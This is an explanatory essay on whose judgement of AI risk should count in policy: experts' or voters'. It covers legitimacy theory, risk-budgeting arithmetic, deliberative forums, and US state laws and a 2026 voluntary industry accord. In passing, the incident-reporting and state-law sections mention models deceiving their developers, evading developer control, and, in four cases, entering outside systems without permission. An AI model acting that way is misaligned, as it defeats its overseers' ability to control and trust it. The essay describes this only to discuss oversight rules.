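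The six economic policies are more informative because Karger and colleagues named specific taxes. Among the public, 78.5% supported retraining with a small payroll tax, and 47.9% supported basic income with a 15% VAT. The tax can't explain the whole difference, since people may prefer help for workers who lose their jobs to payments for everyone. Most people would seem to gain from the basic income policy, because a $12,000 annual payment would exceed the new tax for anyone who spent less than $80,000 a year, even if shops passed the whole 15% on to customers. Opponents may have disliked the idea of basic income, doubted the arithmetic or reacted to the size of the tax.

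Voters also face a trade-off, because choosing a candidate for one policy can mean accepting others they dislike. In Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71% preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. But few voters rank AI among the country's biggest issues, so a candidate whose promise of stricter rules pleases most voters may still lose many of them over the cost of living.

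## Whose judgement of risk should count

A legislator who knows what experts and voters want still has to decide whom to follow when they disagree, as they do about the pace of AI development. Polls can't settle this, because a majority can be wrong about a danger, and being correct about it doesn't give experts the right to decide for everyone else. The arguments on both sides depend on what makes a decision legitimate.

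### Rightful and accepted decisions

Legitimacy can mean a moral standard or a fact about what people accept. In the moral sense, a government is legitimate only if it has a good justification for its power, whatever people believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) associates the other sense with the sociologist Max Weber, who held that a government is legitimate if the people living under it believe it is.

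A law can be legitimate in one sense but not the other. If AI companies secretly paid the officials who wrote a licensing law, the public might accept the law, but it would fail the moral standard. If Congress passed a licensing law openly and fairly and half the country refused to recognise it, the law could meet the moral standard but lack acceptance. Polls measure only acceptance, so the 86% support for independent safety standards suggests that the public would accept those standards, but not that the standards would be morally right.

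Gruetzemacher and colleagues urge governments to consider citizens' views as well as experts' because citizens "hold collective power". This argument is about public acceptance, since a government that ignores voters may lose office. It is not a reason to listen to people without power, such as children. A moral argument for considering the public's views needs a different basis, such as people's right to a say in the risks they bear.

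The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguishes two kinds of democratic legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from responding to what the governed want, and output legitimacy comes from solving their common problems effectively. If Congress slowed AI development because most voters wanted it to, the decision would have input legitimacy even if the slowdown achieved little. If a government laboratory found and blocked a way for terrorists to use AI to design a virus, its work would have output legitimacy even if hardly any voters had heard of it.

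In *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, Scharpf (2003) argues that neither kind of legitimacy can fully replace the other. Independent central banks and regulators make choices that voters never approved, but a legislature sets their purpose and can take away their independence. He also argues that a decision needs more justification the more it interferes with people's lives, liberty or property. On that view, experts could settle the format of a safety report with little public involvement, but permitting a technology that might kill millions, or banning one that many jobs depend on, would need much stronger backing.

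### The case for experts

Stephen Breyer, who joined the US Supreme Court in 1994, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made influential arguments for leaving much of risk regulation to experts. Neither argument was about AI. In outline, they run as follows:

1. The size of a risk is a question of fact.
2. The public misjudges such facts in predictable ways, and legislators act on the misjudgements.
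3. Experts shielded from public alarm would judge the facts better.
4. Governments should therefore give such experts much of the power to regulate risk.

Breyer's evidence came from health and safety rules. Zubler (1994), reviewing Breyer's 1993 book *Breaking the Vicious Circle*, describes a waste dump in New Hampshire where spending an extra $9.3 million raised the number of days a year that children could safely eat the soil from 70 to 245, although the site was a swamp and no children ate the soil. One aviation rule cost about $100,000 for each life it saved, while a hazardous waste rule cost $4.2 billion, 42,000 times as much. A sewage rule designed to save one life every five years would have caused ten deaths over the same period because it encouraged burning waste.

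Breyer blamed a vicious circle in which public alarm leads Congress to pass strict but inconsistent laws, and the failures of those laws, together with scientists' visible uncertainty, alarm the public further. He proposed a small, prestigious group of civil servants, insulated from politics, who would set priorities across the government. A similar group for AI risks might compare biased software, cyber attacks and engineered viruses, and move money to wherever it would prevent the most harm, regardless of which risk had been in the news.

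Critics argue that assessing risk involves values as well as facts. Slovic wrote in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* (1999) that "danger is real, but risk is socially constructed". A virus kills people whatever anyone thinks about it, but people have to choose how to combine deaths, injuries and probabilities into a measure of risk. Fischhoff, Watson and Hope, in *Defining Risk* (1984), call that choice a political act that expresses the values of whoever makes it. People also have to choose how broadly to define a hazard. In an example from the National Academies, regulators can assess a narrow class of pollutants such as dioxins or treat thousands of chlorine compounds as one hazard, with very different consequences for the chemical industry.

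Experts can estimate how many people an AI system might kill and how likely that is, but knowing how AI works does not help them decide whether to rank systems by expected deaths or by what will probably happen. Suppose a medical chatbot kills 100 people a year through bad advice, while a biology model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of helping someone start an epidemic that kills 2 million. The biology model's expected toll is 2,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 200 deaths a year, twice the chatbot's, so it is the greater risk by expected deaths. But in 9,999 years out of 10,000, only the chatbot kills anyone, so the chatbot is the greater risk by what will probably happen.

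That doesn't make risk a matter of opinion, because once people choose expected deaths as the measure, anyone who thinks the chatbot is the greater risk is mistaken.

The second premise, that the public misjudges the facts, has better support, but the mistakes go in both directions. Breyer cited a 1990 study by science advisers to the Environmental Protection Agency, which found that the public worried a great deal about industrial pollution of rivers and little about radon, while the agency's experts had the opposite priorities. Rule by experts could therefore mean stricter regulation than the public asks for. This could happen with AI too, since the public in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel thought a major AI disaster by 2050 much less likely than the experts did.

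A deeper objection is that some apparent mistakes about risk express values. According to the Cultural Cognition Project (2016), Sunstein attributed public conflict over risk to quick, intuitive thinking and wanted to give more power to insulated agencies, whose staff would reason more deliberately. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005), in *Fear of Democracy*, replied that people tend to form views of risk that fit their idea of a good society. If so, a cost-benefit analysis by experts removes some of the public's values, as well as its errors, from the law.

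Kahan (2005), in *The Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein*, uses gun control as an example. He argues that people who value equality and solidarity want stricter gun laws more because they dislike what guns stand for than because they expect the laws to save lives. Experts may know more about how many people guns kill, but in his view they have "no special competence" to say what kind of society the law should express.

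Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, replied that letting values shape factual beliefs is itself a failure of reasoning. In his view, someone who thinks a technology is deadly because they dislike the companies that sell it is still wrong about the deaths. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, argued that a commitment to democracy rules out simply dismissing popular views as products of faulty reasoning. But they conceded that it does not require respecting every popular view regardless of how mistaken it is about the facts.

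Sunstein has the stronger case on what the facts are, and Kahan and Slovic have the stronger case on what people may reasonably want once they know them. One way to separate the two is to ask whether a person would still want a policy after learning the facts. Suppose a voter opposes using AI to screen job applicants because it seems to discriminate more than human recruiters do. If evidence shows that it discriminates less and the voter drops the objection, a legislature had no good reason to act on the earlier view. If the voter still objects, because a person should answer for decisions about someone's livelihood, the objection expresses a value that a machine learning researcher has no better claim to judge than the voter.

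Kahan admits that values can also be unjust. He sees a possible advantage in the dry language of costs and benefits, which can keep a dispute about safety from becoming a contest over whose way of life the law endorses. Disputes about AI could now become such a contest, because liberals and conservatives have moved apart since 2023 in how much they worry about human extinction.

Experts shielded from voters would probably not always judge better, either. In another review called *Breaking the Vicious Circle*, Williams criticises Breyer for almost completely neglecting interest groups. Industry can still influence a regulator that is insulated from voters, and AI companies employ many of the people best qualified to regulate them.

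Somebody has to decide who assesses the risks of AI. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, AI specialists put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12% and superforecasters put it at 2.1%. A government that appointed only one of these groups would largely determine the estimate by that choice.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Joseph Raz holds that an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directions than by relying on their own judgement. Sailors have reason to avoid storms, so a coastguard with accurate forecasts passes this test. AI experts might eventually pass it on job losses or cyber attacks, but they have no record of accurate forecasts about the collapse of civilisation. They may still be right about that risk, but they have to persuade others with evidence and arguments rather than expect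 deference.

An AI regulator would have the same difficulty winning public confidence. Breyer hoped that good results would gradually build trust, as he thought they had for the US military, but the public can't easily see a catastrophe that a regulator has prevented.

Breyer's proposal was also criticized as undemocratic. At Breyer's Senate confirmation hearing, Joseph Biden called him "presumptuous and elitist". Breyer had already answered in his book that representative democracy always involves delegation. He argued that a single expert group would replace many scattered decisions with a few policy choices and publish its criteria, making it easier for Congress and the public to see what the government was doing. This is a good answer as long as Congress can overrule the group. In Scharpf's account, that power also makes independent agencies legitimate.

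Zubler accepted much of this but objected that people have different attitudes to risk. A patient who knows the odds can decide whether to take a medicine, so a government should often provide information instead of imposing one answer. This approach works less well for societal-scale risks. Nobody can opt out of the risk of a war or a market crash while their neighbours accept it, so any decision about such risks applies to everybody.

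### The case for the public

The main argument for public judgement is that people who bear a serious risk should have a say in whether others may impose it. Everyone bears the societal-scale risks of AI, and AI researchers can't consent on everyone's behalf, especially if they expect to gain from the technology.

The idea that power over people requires their consent goes back at least to the philosopher John Locke. Taken strictly, it would give each person a veto, so any one of 174 million registered voters could stop the development of AI or a law that restricts it. Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, points out that the search for consensus can prevent any effective solution, so in practice giving people a say usually means giving them a vote.

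Scharpf argues that majority rule is justified only if the majority also cares about the minority's welfare. Suppose lending software wrongly rejects 5% of applicants, nearly all from one ethnic group, and makes loans slightly cheaper for everyone else. A selfish majority would vote to keep the software. A system that relies on public judgement therefore also needs legal rights and courts that can enforce them against a majority.

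The experts' stake in the industry is a reason not to let them decide alone, even without proof that it biases their estimates. A judge who owns shares in a company should not hear its case, however honest the judge is, because the losing side would have no good way to check whether the shares affected the ruling. A witness who owns shares may still testify, and AI researchers can likewise give evidence about risks without making the final decision.

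Members of the public have stakes too. A truck driver may want to keep a job, and an investor may want AI companies to grow. A large electorate includes people with opposing interests, but the members of a small panel of AI researchers may all have the same interest.

In *AI safety on whose terms?*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) questioned who sets research priorities. They wrote that major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing systems. They argued that the prevailing technical agenda was inadequate and that only a sociotechnical approach could limit AI's current and future dangers.

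In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, a summary of the article, Lazar's research group explains that the sociotechnical approach looks at an AI system as part of a wider system of people and institutions. Engineers who test a hiring program, for example, might measure only its errors. Researchers using the sociotechnical approach would also ask whether recruiters ever overrule the program and whether rejected applicants can appeal.

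This supports consulting a wider range of experts at least as much as it supports public control. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes a November 2023 meeting of AI safety researchers and researchers on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. The McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, reporting on a workshop that Lazar co-organised, noted that much work on AI safety leaves out community advocacy groups, which may have significant knowledge. For instance, a tenants' association might be the first to notice that screening software keeps rejecting people who pay their rent. But such groups, like professors, are not elected by voters and don't necessarily represent the public.

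*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that people should judge all efforts to prevent harm from AI on their merits, including work on bias, misinformation and privacy that safety researchers have often treated as marginal. Judging them this way would stop researchers from excluding a harm just by defining safety narrowly. It would not show how to weigh a reduction in discrimination against a lower chance of an epidemic, because that depends on how much people care about each.

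One objection to relying on the public's judgement is that people know little about AI and their answers change with the wording of the question. This objection applies more strongly to their probability estimates than to their preference for caution, which appears in polls with quite different questions. Elections do not solve the problem of people knowing little. Scharpf notes that campaigns are a poor setting for seeking the truth because parties are competing for office.

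Another reply is that many of the people at risk can't vote in US elections. Scharpf describes a similar problem with the German central bank. Its interest rates could affect unemployment in France, where nobody had voted for its policy. Registered US voters are about 2% of the world's population, but an epidemic started with the help of an American AI system could spread anywhere. Future people can't vote in any country. A US majority could therefore accept a risk that would fall mainly on others.

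Giving the decision to experts doesn't fix this, because foreigners and future people did not choose the experts either. International oversight, which more than half of both experts and voters preferred in 2023, could at least include other countries' governments. But Scharpf argues that majority rule depends on a shared identity, so Americans might refuse to let other countries outvote them on AI, just as most of the world might refuse to let Americans decide.

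Agreements that each government accepts avoid that problem, though they rarely give anyone exactly what they want. Scharpf suggests that voters can reasonably ask only that such an agreement serve them better than no agreement would. By that standard, an American who wanted a worldwide pause could accept a treaty that only required safety tests. Future people would still depend on how much people alive today care about them.

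### Likelihood, impact and acceptability

Expert and public judgements should count differently in different parts of a decision about risk. Judging how likely a harm is depends mainly on evidence. Judging how bad it would be depends partly on evidence about its effects and partly on how much people care about them. Whether the risk is acceptable is mostly a question of values, because it depends on what people would give up to reduce it and who should bear the loss.

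Suppose slowing AI development has a downside *C* and would remove a risk with likelihood *p* and harm *H*. If nothing else matters, the slowdown is worthwhile when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C*/*H*. For someone who considers the harm 20 times as bad as the downside, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. The AI specialists' estimate of 12% would justify the slowdown, but the superforecasters' 2.1% would not.

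For someone who considers the harm 200 times as bad as the slowdown, the threshold is 0.5%, and both estimates would justify the slowdown. People can therefore sometimes agree on a policy while experts still disagree, which is useful for AI because the experts could disagree for decades. But if the slowdown would remove only a tenth of the risk, the threshold rises to 5%, and the decision again depends on which experts are right.

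The division between facts and values is clearer for some risks than for others:

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse of civilisation | Factual, but with no past AI cases to check | Nearly everyone would think it terrible, but not how much worse than a smaller disaster | How much to give up now for a lower chance of collapse |
| Misinformation | Researchers can measure how far false claims spread | Effects on elections are factual but hard to trace, while their importance depends on values | How much power over speech to give governments and companies |
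| Systemic bias | Depends on what people count as unfair | Researchers can count lost jobs and loans, but not how wrong unequal treatment is | Whether benefits for most people can justify losses for a few |

Values affect even how governments use estimates of the likelihood that civilisation will collapse. A government may give up benefits for nothing if it acts on the highest estimate, or fail to prevent a disaster if it acts on the lowest. Experts can explain how they reached their estimates, but deciding which mistake would be worse is a value judgement.

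Other disagreements about collapse are factual. In the 2023 survey, Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that voters who thought a financial meltdown likely also tended to think catastrophic risks likely, while experts treated the two as more independent. Researchers could examine whether past financial crises led to famine or the fall of governments, which might show whether voters are right to connect financial meltdown with catastrophe.

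Some of the disagreement about the impact of misinformation may also be factual. Voters' ratings of the impact of a collapse in reliable information were correlated with their ratings of economic harms, but experts' ratings were not. Voters may therefore expect false information to do more economic damage than experts do. But two people who agree that false claims will change 1% of votes can still disagree about whether that is a nuisance or an attack on democracy. Somebody must also decide which claims count as misinformation, and leaving that entirely to experts would give them power over political speech.

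The division works least well for systemic bias, because nobody can estimate how likely unfair treatment is before deciding what counts as unfair. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 80 in group A and 50 in group B would repay it. Software that predicted repayment perfectly would approve 80% of group A and 50% of group B. Some people would call this fair because everyone who would repay gets a loan. Others would call it biased, especially if group B is poorer because of past discrimination. Approving 65% of each group would mean rejecting 15 people in group A who would repay and lending to 15 in group B who would not. A statistician can calculate these results, but a legislature has to decide which kind of fairness the law requires.

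Experts and voters disagreed in 2023 about how fast AI should be developed, a question that involves both facts and values. One voter may want a slowdown because a catastrophe seems likely, and another because they are unwilling to risk their job for gains that go mostly to other people. New evidence could change the first voter's mind but might give the second no reason to reconsider. Pollsters could start to distinguish these two kinds of voter by asking whether respondents would still want a slowdown if the chance of catastrophe were a tenth of what they had thought.

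## How rules and institutions can take account of both groups

Gruetzemacher and colleagues advise governments to study the causes of a harm when experts and voters disagree about its likelihood, and its effects when they disagree about its impact. They also recommend balancing efforts to reduce harm across all classes of risk. The research advice is useful for factual disagreements, but ratings of likelihood and impact can't show how a government should divide its money.

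### Research where the groups disagree

Misuse is a good place to start, because voters rated terrorism with AI as both more likely and more harmful than experts did. To narrow the gap on likelihood, researchers could test whether an AI system helps people with no scientific training get further with a harmless laboratory task. To narrow the gap on impact, they could estimate how far an engineered virus would spread before hospitals noticed it. Research won't close a gap that comes from values or from how people use a rating slider, but it could show how much of the gap is factual.

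Gruetzemacher and colleagues also suggest that policies on likely harms can focus on prevention, and that unlikely but severe harms are harder to deal with. A government shouldn't apply this too strictly. People are already losing privacy, so helping those whose data has leaked may do more good than trying to stop every leak. Extinction is much less likely, but it would leave nobody to help afterwards, so prevention is the only useful policy.

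### Dividing money between risks

Experts and voters both considered economic risks and accidents moderately likely and moderately harmful, and existential risks unlikely but very harmful. Gruetzemacher and colleagues infer from this that governments should favour neither near nor distant risks, and that balancing effort between them might best calm people's concerns. But a government could calm people without reducing harm, for example with a well-publicised privacy law that it never enforced.

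To turn ratings into a budget, a government needs a rule. According to Saeri and colleagues, the risk management standard ISO 31000 advises ranking risks by likelihood multiplied by impact and allocating effort in proportion to expected harm. These invented figures show how much then depends on the impact scale:

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Likelihood × impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 70% | 50 | 35 |
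| Extinction, on a slider that ends at 100 | 5% | 100 | 5 |
| Extinction, if it is 1,000 times as bad as loss of privacy | 5% | 50,000 | 2,500 |

On the slider's scale, privacy would get 87.5% of the money for these two risks. But the slider ends at "catastrophic", so nobody can rate extinction as more than twice as bad as a harm they put at 50. If extinction is a thousand times as bad as loss of privacy, privacy would get 1.4%.

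In this example, loss of privacy is 14 times as likely as extinction, so extinction is the greater risk if it is more than 14 times as bad. Most people would probably agree that it is. But the likelihood of extinction is at least as uncertain as its impact. The college graduates who answered in odds put the chance of extinction from AI at 1 in 30 million, and at that likelihood extinction would have to be 21 million times as bad as loss of privacy to rank as high.

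The risk specialists' severity scale has a similar limit, since it puts every death toll above a million in the top level. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that harms in the same level may not be equivalent. Permanent authoritarian rule, for instance, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

Even a perfect measure of expected harm would not show how much harm a given amount of spending could prevent. On the slider's scale, cutting the likelihood of privacy loss from 70% to 69% removes 0.5 points of expected harm, while cutting the likelihood of extinction from 5% to 4% removes 1 point. An extra dollar could therefore prevent more harm if spent on extinction, even though privacy loss has the higher total expected harm. But removing a fifth of the risk of extinction may be far more difficult than removing a seventieth of the risk to privacy, and an opinion survey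 can't show how much more difficult.

Spending equally on each class would be arbitrary too. The environmental class has one scenario and the existential class three, so the environmental scenario would get three times as much as each existential one. If Gruetzemacher and colleagues had sorted the same 18 scenarios into different classes, the balanced budget would be different even though people's opinions were the same.

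The ratings are more useful for showing which risks a government can't neglect than for deciding how much to do about each. Voters considered bias likely and extinction among the worst harms, which is a reason to do some work on every class of risk. The amount should depend on which measures are effective and what people are willing to give up for them.

### Standards and audits

Independent standards and audits suit a public that distrusts both AI companies and the government, because people outside both do much of the checking. Experts can design the tests, while an elected legislature decides which harms the tests must cover.

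An audit can be only as strict as the standard it checks against. Under Illinois's SB 315, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it complies with the law and to assess its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Suppose a developer promises to test its models once a year for their ability to help make biological weapons. If it does, the auditor may report that it kept its promise, even if it releases a new model every month. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, who may not want to lose a client.

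### Incident reports

Incident reporting could give experts some of the feedback they lack on societal-scale risks. If companies report how often their models escape control, experts and voters can compare their estimates with a count. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* lists incidents that developers would have to report under the Illinois bill, including a loss of control that causes death or injury. Developers would also have to report a model that deceives them, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The deception rule is especially useful because it can reveal a danger before anyone gets hurt.

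The speed of incident reporting also matters. New York will require reports of critical incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Counting incidents is a poor way to estimate the risk of rare disasters. If the chance of an AI disaster were 45% every year, there would be a 5% chance of five years without one (0.55⁵ = 0.05). Five years without a disaster therefore rule out only annual chances above about 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out an annual chance above 1% would take about 300 years without a disaster. Incident reports also miss gradual harms, such as a slow loss of privacy, because these have no specific date to report.

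### Public comment

US agencies usually publish a draft regulation and invite written comments before making it final. These comments are a good source of arguments. A nurse, for example, might point out that a safety rule for medical software would fail on a night shift, which neither an AI researcher nor a pollster would think to ask about. But comments are a poor measure of public opinion, because people choose whether to comment and companies can pay lawyers to write long submissions.

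The public also needs a draft to comment on. The Trump administration issued an executive order on advanced AI in June 2026, but by 13 October it had not published its framework for AI models, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Conner calls the framework a de facto licensing system and notes that even which models it covered was unclear.

### Assemblies and deliberative polls

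One objection to following public opinion is that most people know little about AI. To address this, organisers of a deliberative poll survey a sample of the public, give participants balanced information, let them question experts and discuss the issue in small groups, and then survey them again. They often also survey a control group that does not deliberate, to see how much opinion would have changed anyway. A citizens' assembly usually meets for longer and writes joint recommendations. Both methods can help separate objections based on mistakes from those based on values, by showing which ones people still hold once they know the facts.

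The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a November 2025 forum on AI agents, which are systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. The 503 participants from the United States and India favoured agents for low-risk tasks. They were cautious about medical and financial tasks, but open to these riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completes an action. A poll asking only whether AI should handle people's money would not have shown that their openness depended on safeguards.

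Meta, Microsoft and four other companies collaborated on the forum, which discussed how to develop and deploy agents. That question is narrower than whether companies should slow down, which experts and voters disagreed about in 2023.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes another of the lab's projects. In October 2025, 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's AI law, which regulates software that makes decisions about people. The topics included work, health care and housing. The control groups had 273 and 67 people.

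Samples of this size can detect only large differences. If about half of each group gives the same answer after the deliberation, a gap of up to 9 percentage points between the national participants and their control group could be due to chance. For Colorado, the figure is 18 points. Comparing each person's answers before and after the deliberation is more precise, which is one reason to survey people twice.

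Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports figures from before and after a forum held in several countries, with a control group of about 1,000 people. In Turkey, the share of participants who had used AI rose from nearly 70% to 84%. Some may have tried a chatbot in between, while others may have learned that software they already used counted as AI. Participants became more familiar with AI, or at least more aware of it, but these figures don't show that they came to see its risks as experts do.

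The public event at Harvard University provides a more direct test, because its surveys covered both self-described experts and the rest of the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that every expert who changed their risk estimate lowered it, which was not true of any other group. Agreement that AI risk should be a global priority rose during the event, to 96% of those who answered both surveys. The audience as a whole also became more confident in its views, including people whose estimates had not changed. The event therefore did not simply move everyone to one expert position. However, this audience had chosen to attend, and the general public might react differently.

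It is also unclear which experts citizens should move towards, because the experts disagree. If a citizen raised their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 from 6% to 10% after a weekend of discussion, they would move closer to the AI specialists' estimate of 12% but further from the superforecasters' 2.1%.

The content of the briefing matters too. In a survey by the Program for Public Consultation (2025), respondents read about both the benefits of AI and concerns about it. The text said that people directly involved in developing AI share these concerns. That is true, but it gives the concerns more authority, which could influence the answers.

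Deliberation is expensive because small groups need moderators. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* investigates whether an AI-assisted moderator can produce some of the effects of a face-to-face deliberative poll. If it can, many more people could take part, perhaps even in the national day of discussion before an election that Ackerman and Fishkin proposed in 2004. Lawmakers could still ignore the participants' recommendations unless they had agreed in advance to vote on them.

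### Public input to the rules for models

AI companies write rules for how their models should behave, such as what a chatbot may tell someone who asks for medical advice. Siu (2025), in *Let the Public Govern AI*, objects that small groups often make these rules in private, although the rules affect millions of people.

*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) describes a process for combining public opinion with expert knowledge. Large numbers of people take part in online dialogues, and bridging-based ranking identifies statements that people with different views support. Suppose 95% of liberals and 45% of conservatives support one rule, while 68% of liberals and 66% of conservatives support another. If the two groups are the same size, the first rule has higher average support, 70% against 67%. Bridging-based ranking would place the second rule higher because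 most people in both groups support it.

This could work well for false information, privacy and bias, because a company can change how its model handles them. It would do little about monopolies or an arms race, which depend on what companies and governments do rather than on how a chatbot answers. A company can also ignore the result or reverse it later, unless a law prevents that.

### Which risks US policy covers

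On 1 July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The vote let states keep the power to act on the risks that experts and voters rate highest, but it did not itself reduce those risks. The dispute continued, and *Patchwork or Consensus* (2026), from the Institute for Family Studies, cites a December 2025 presidential action against state "obstruction" of national AI policy and March 2026 recommendations for federal legislation.

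California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose systems. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' definitions of catastrophic risk as virtually identical. California's SB 53 covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee notes that the harm must come from a single incident in which the model takes one of several listed actions. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), these include helping to create weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyber attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, and evading its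 developer's control.

The table compares that definition with the risks that voters rated most likely or most harmful in 2023 and the five that risk specialists rated most severe in 2025. The specialists are a better comparison than the machine learning authors surveyed in 2023 because the specialists' survey was larger and more recent.

| Risk | Who rated it among the highest | Covered by the three state laws |
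|---|---|---|
| Terrorist use of weapons of mass destruction | Voters and specialists | Yes, if the incident is large enough |
| Cyber attacks and AI weapons | Voters and specialists | Partly, for example if the model acts without meaningful human oversight |
| Dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception | Specialists | Partly, if they could lead to a listed kind of incident |
| Extinction and collapse of civilisation | Voters, for impact | Partly, for example through loss of control |
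| False information and information warfare | Voters and specialists | No |
| Monopolies or centralised power | Voters and specialists | No |
| Loss of privacy, economic instability and bias | Voters, for likelihood | No |
| Races between developers or states | Specialists | No |

The laws cover the harms that voters considered worst much better than those they considered most likely. They also cover some of the experts' main concerns. But they leave out false information and concentrated power, which both groups rated highly, so agreement between experts and voters doesn't explain what legislators chose to cover. Deaths and property damage are easier to define than a loss of shared truth, and a law against false information would raise constitutional questions about free speech.

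The requirement for a single incident excludes harms spread over several incidents. A model that helped cause three separate accidents with 40 deaths each would fall below the threshold for deaths, although 120 people had died. The three laws also apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, so they do not cover most of the specialised software that employers and lenders use. Colorado's law comes closer to addressing voters' concern about bias.

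The state laws differ more in how they check companies. SB 53 relies mainly on developers publishing their safety plans and reporting incidents. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that Illinois, unlike California and New York, also requires annual independent audits of large developers. According to Skadden, the audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Until then, Illinois will not require the independent checks that most people say they want.

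Six companies have promised audits sooner. On 29 September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

- controls inside the company that monitor models for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour
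- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the process

The accord names cyber, biological and chemical threats, as well as models that break into computer systems in unintended ways. These are largely the risks the state laws cover, but the accord does not set their threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. It could therefore apply to smaller incidents, such as the four cases in which Anthropic's models entered outside systems without permission.

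However, the accord is voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) objects that the accord lets companies decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. For example, a company that considered privacy unimportant could leave it out of that oversight.

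The accord originally had no deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies have now agreed to hire an auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, they must have minimum internal standards in place and aim to have an independent board committee meet. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet every deadline before an auditor had examined any of its models.

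| Measure | Legal force | Risks covered | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate vote, July 2025 | Removed a proposed ban on state laws | None directly | None |
| California, SB 53 | Law in force since January 2026 | Some from both groups' lists, mostly weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control | Not required |
| New York, RAISE Act | Law from January 2027 | Same | Not required |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Law from January 2027 | Same | Every year, from 2028 at the earliest |
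| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary | Similar, with no minimum size of harm | Companies to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |

None of these measures limits the pace of AI development. On pace, US policy is closer to the experts' views in 2023 than to those of the voters, who were more likely to want a slowdown. The measures also don't create the international oversight that more than half of both groups preferred, because US states can't sign treaties and the accord binds only the six companies.

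A federal law could at least apply the same rules across the country. Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* describes the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in Congress in July 2026. The act would set a uniform national standard requiring independent audits and incident reports. Audits would then cover companies outside Illinois's reach, but the standard could also stop states from adding rules on other risks.

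### Why majority support may not become law

California's first attempt to regulate frontier models failed despite public support. The AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it* reports a poll on SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required audits and a way to shut models down. The institute favours regulation, but it ran the poll with an economist who opposed the bill, which makes one-sided wording less likely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and the next year he signed SB 53, which requires neither audits nor a way to shut models down. According to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, a report that Newsom had ordered recommended transparency and whistleblower protections.

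OpenAI and Meta were among the companies that opposed SB 1047, but that does not prove that lobbying caused the veto. Newsom said he objected because the bill singled out the largest models without considering whether anyone used them in risky settings. Many experts also opposed the bill, so he could have vetoed it on their advice.

Companies have a lobbying advantage over the public when a few of them bear the cost of a rule and many people share the benefit. Suppose a safety rule costs six companies $1 billion in total and is worth $10 to each of 174 million registered voters. The total benefit is $1.74 billion, so the rule is worthwhile overall. But each company would save about $167 million on average by stopping it, while no voter would take a day off work to defend $10.

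Elections could correct this if voters punished politicians who opposed the rule. But few voters choose AI as one of the country's two biggest issues, so a legislator can usually vote against a popular AI bill without losing office. Party division makes federal action even harder, because most bills need 60 of 100 votes in the Senate to end debate, and overriding a president's veto takes two thirds of both chambers. The parties did unite on AI in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to stop a ban on state AI laws, but they did not have to agree on what any law should contain.

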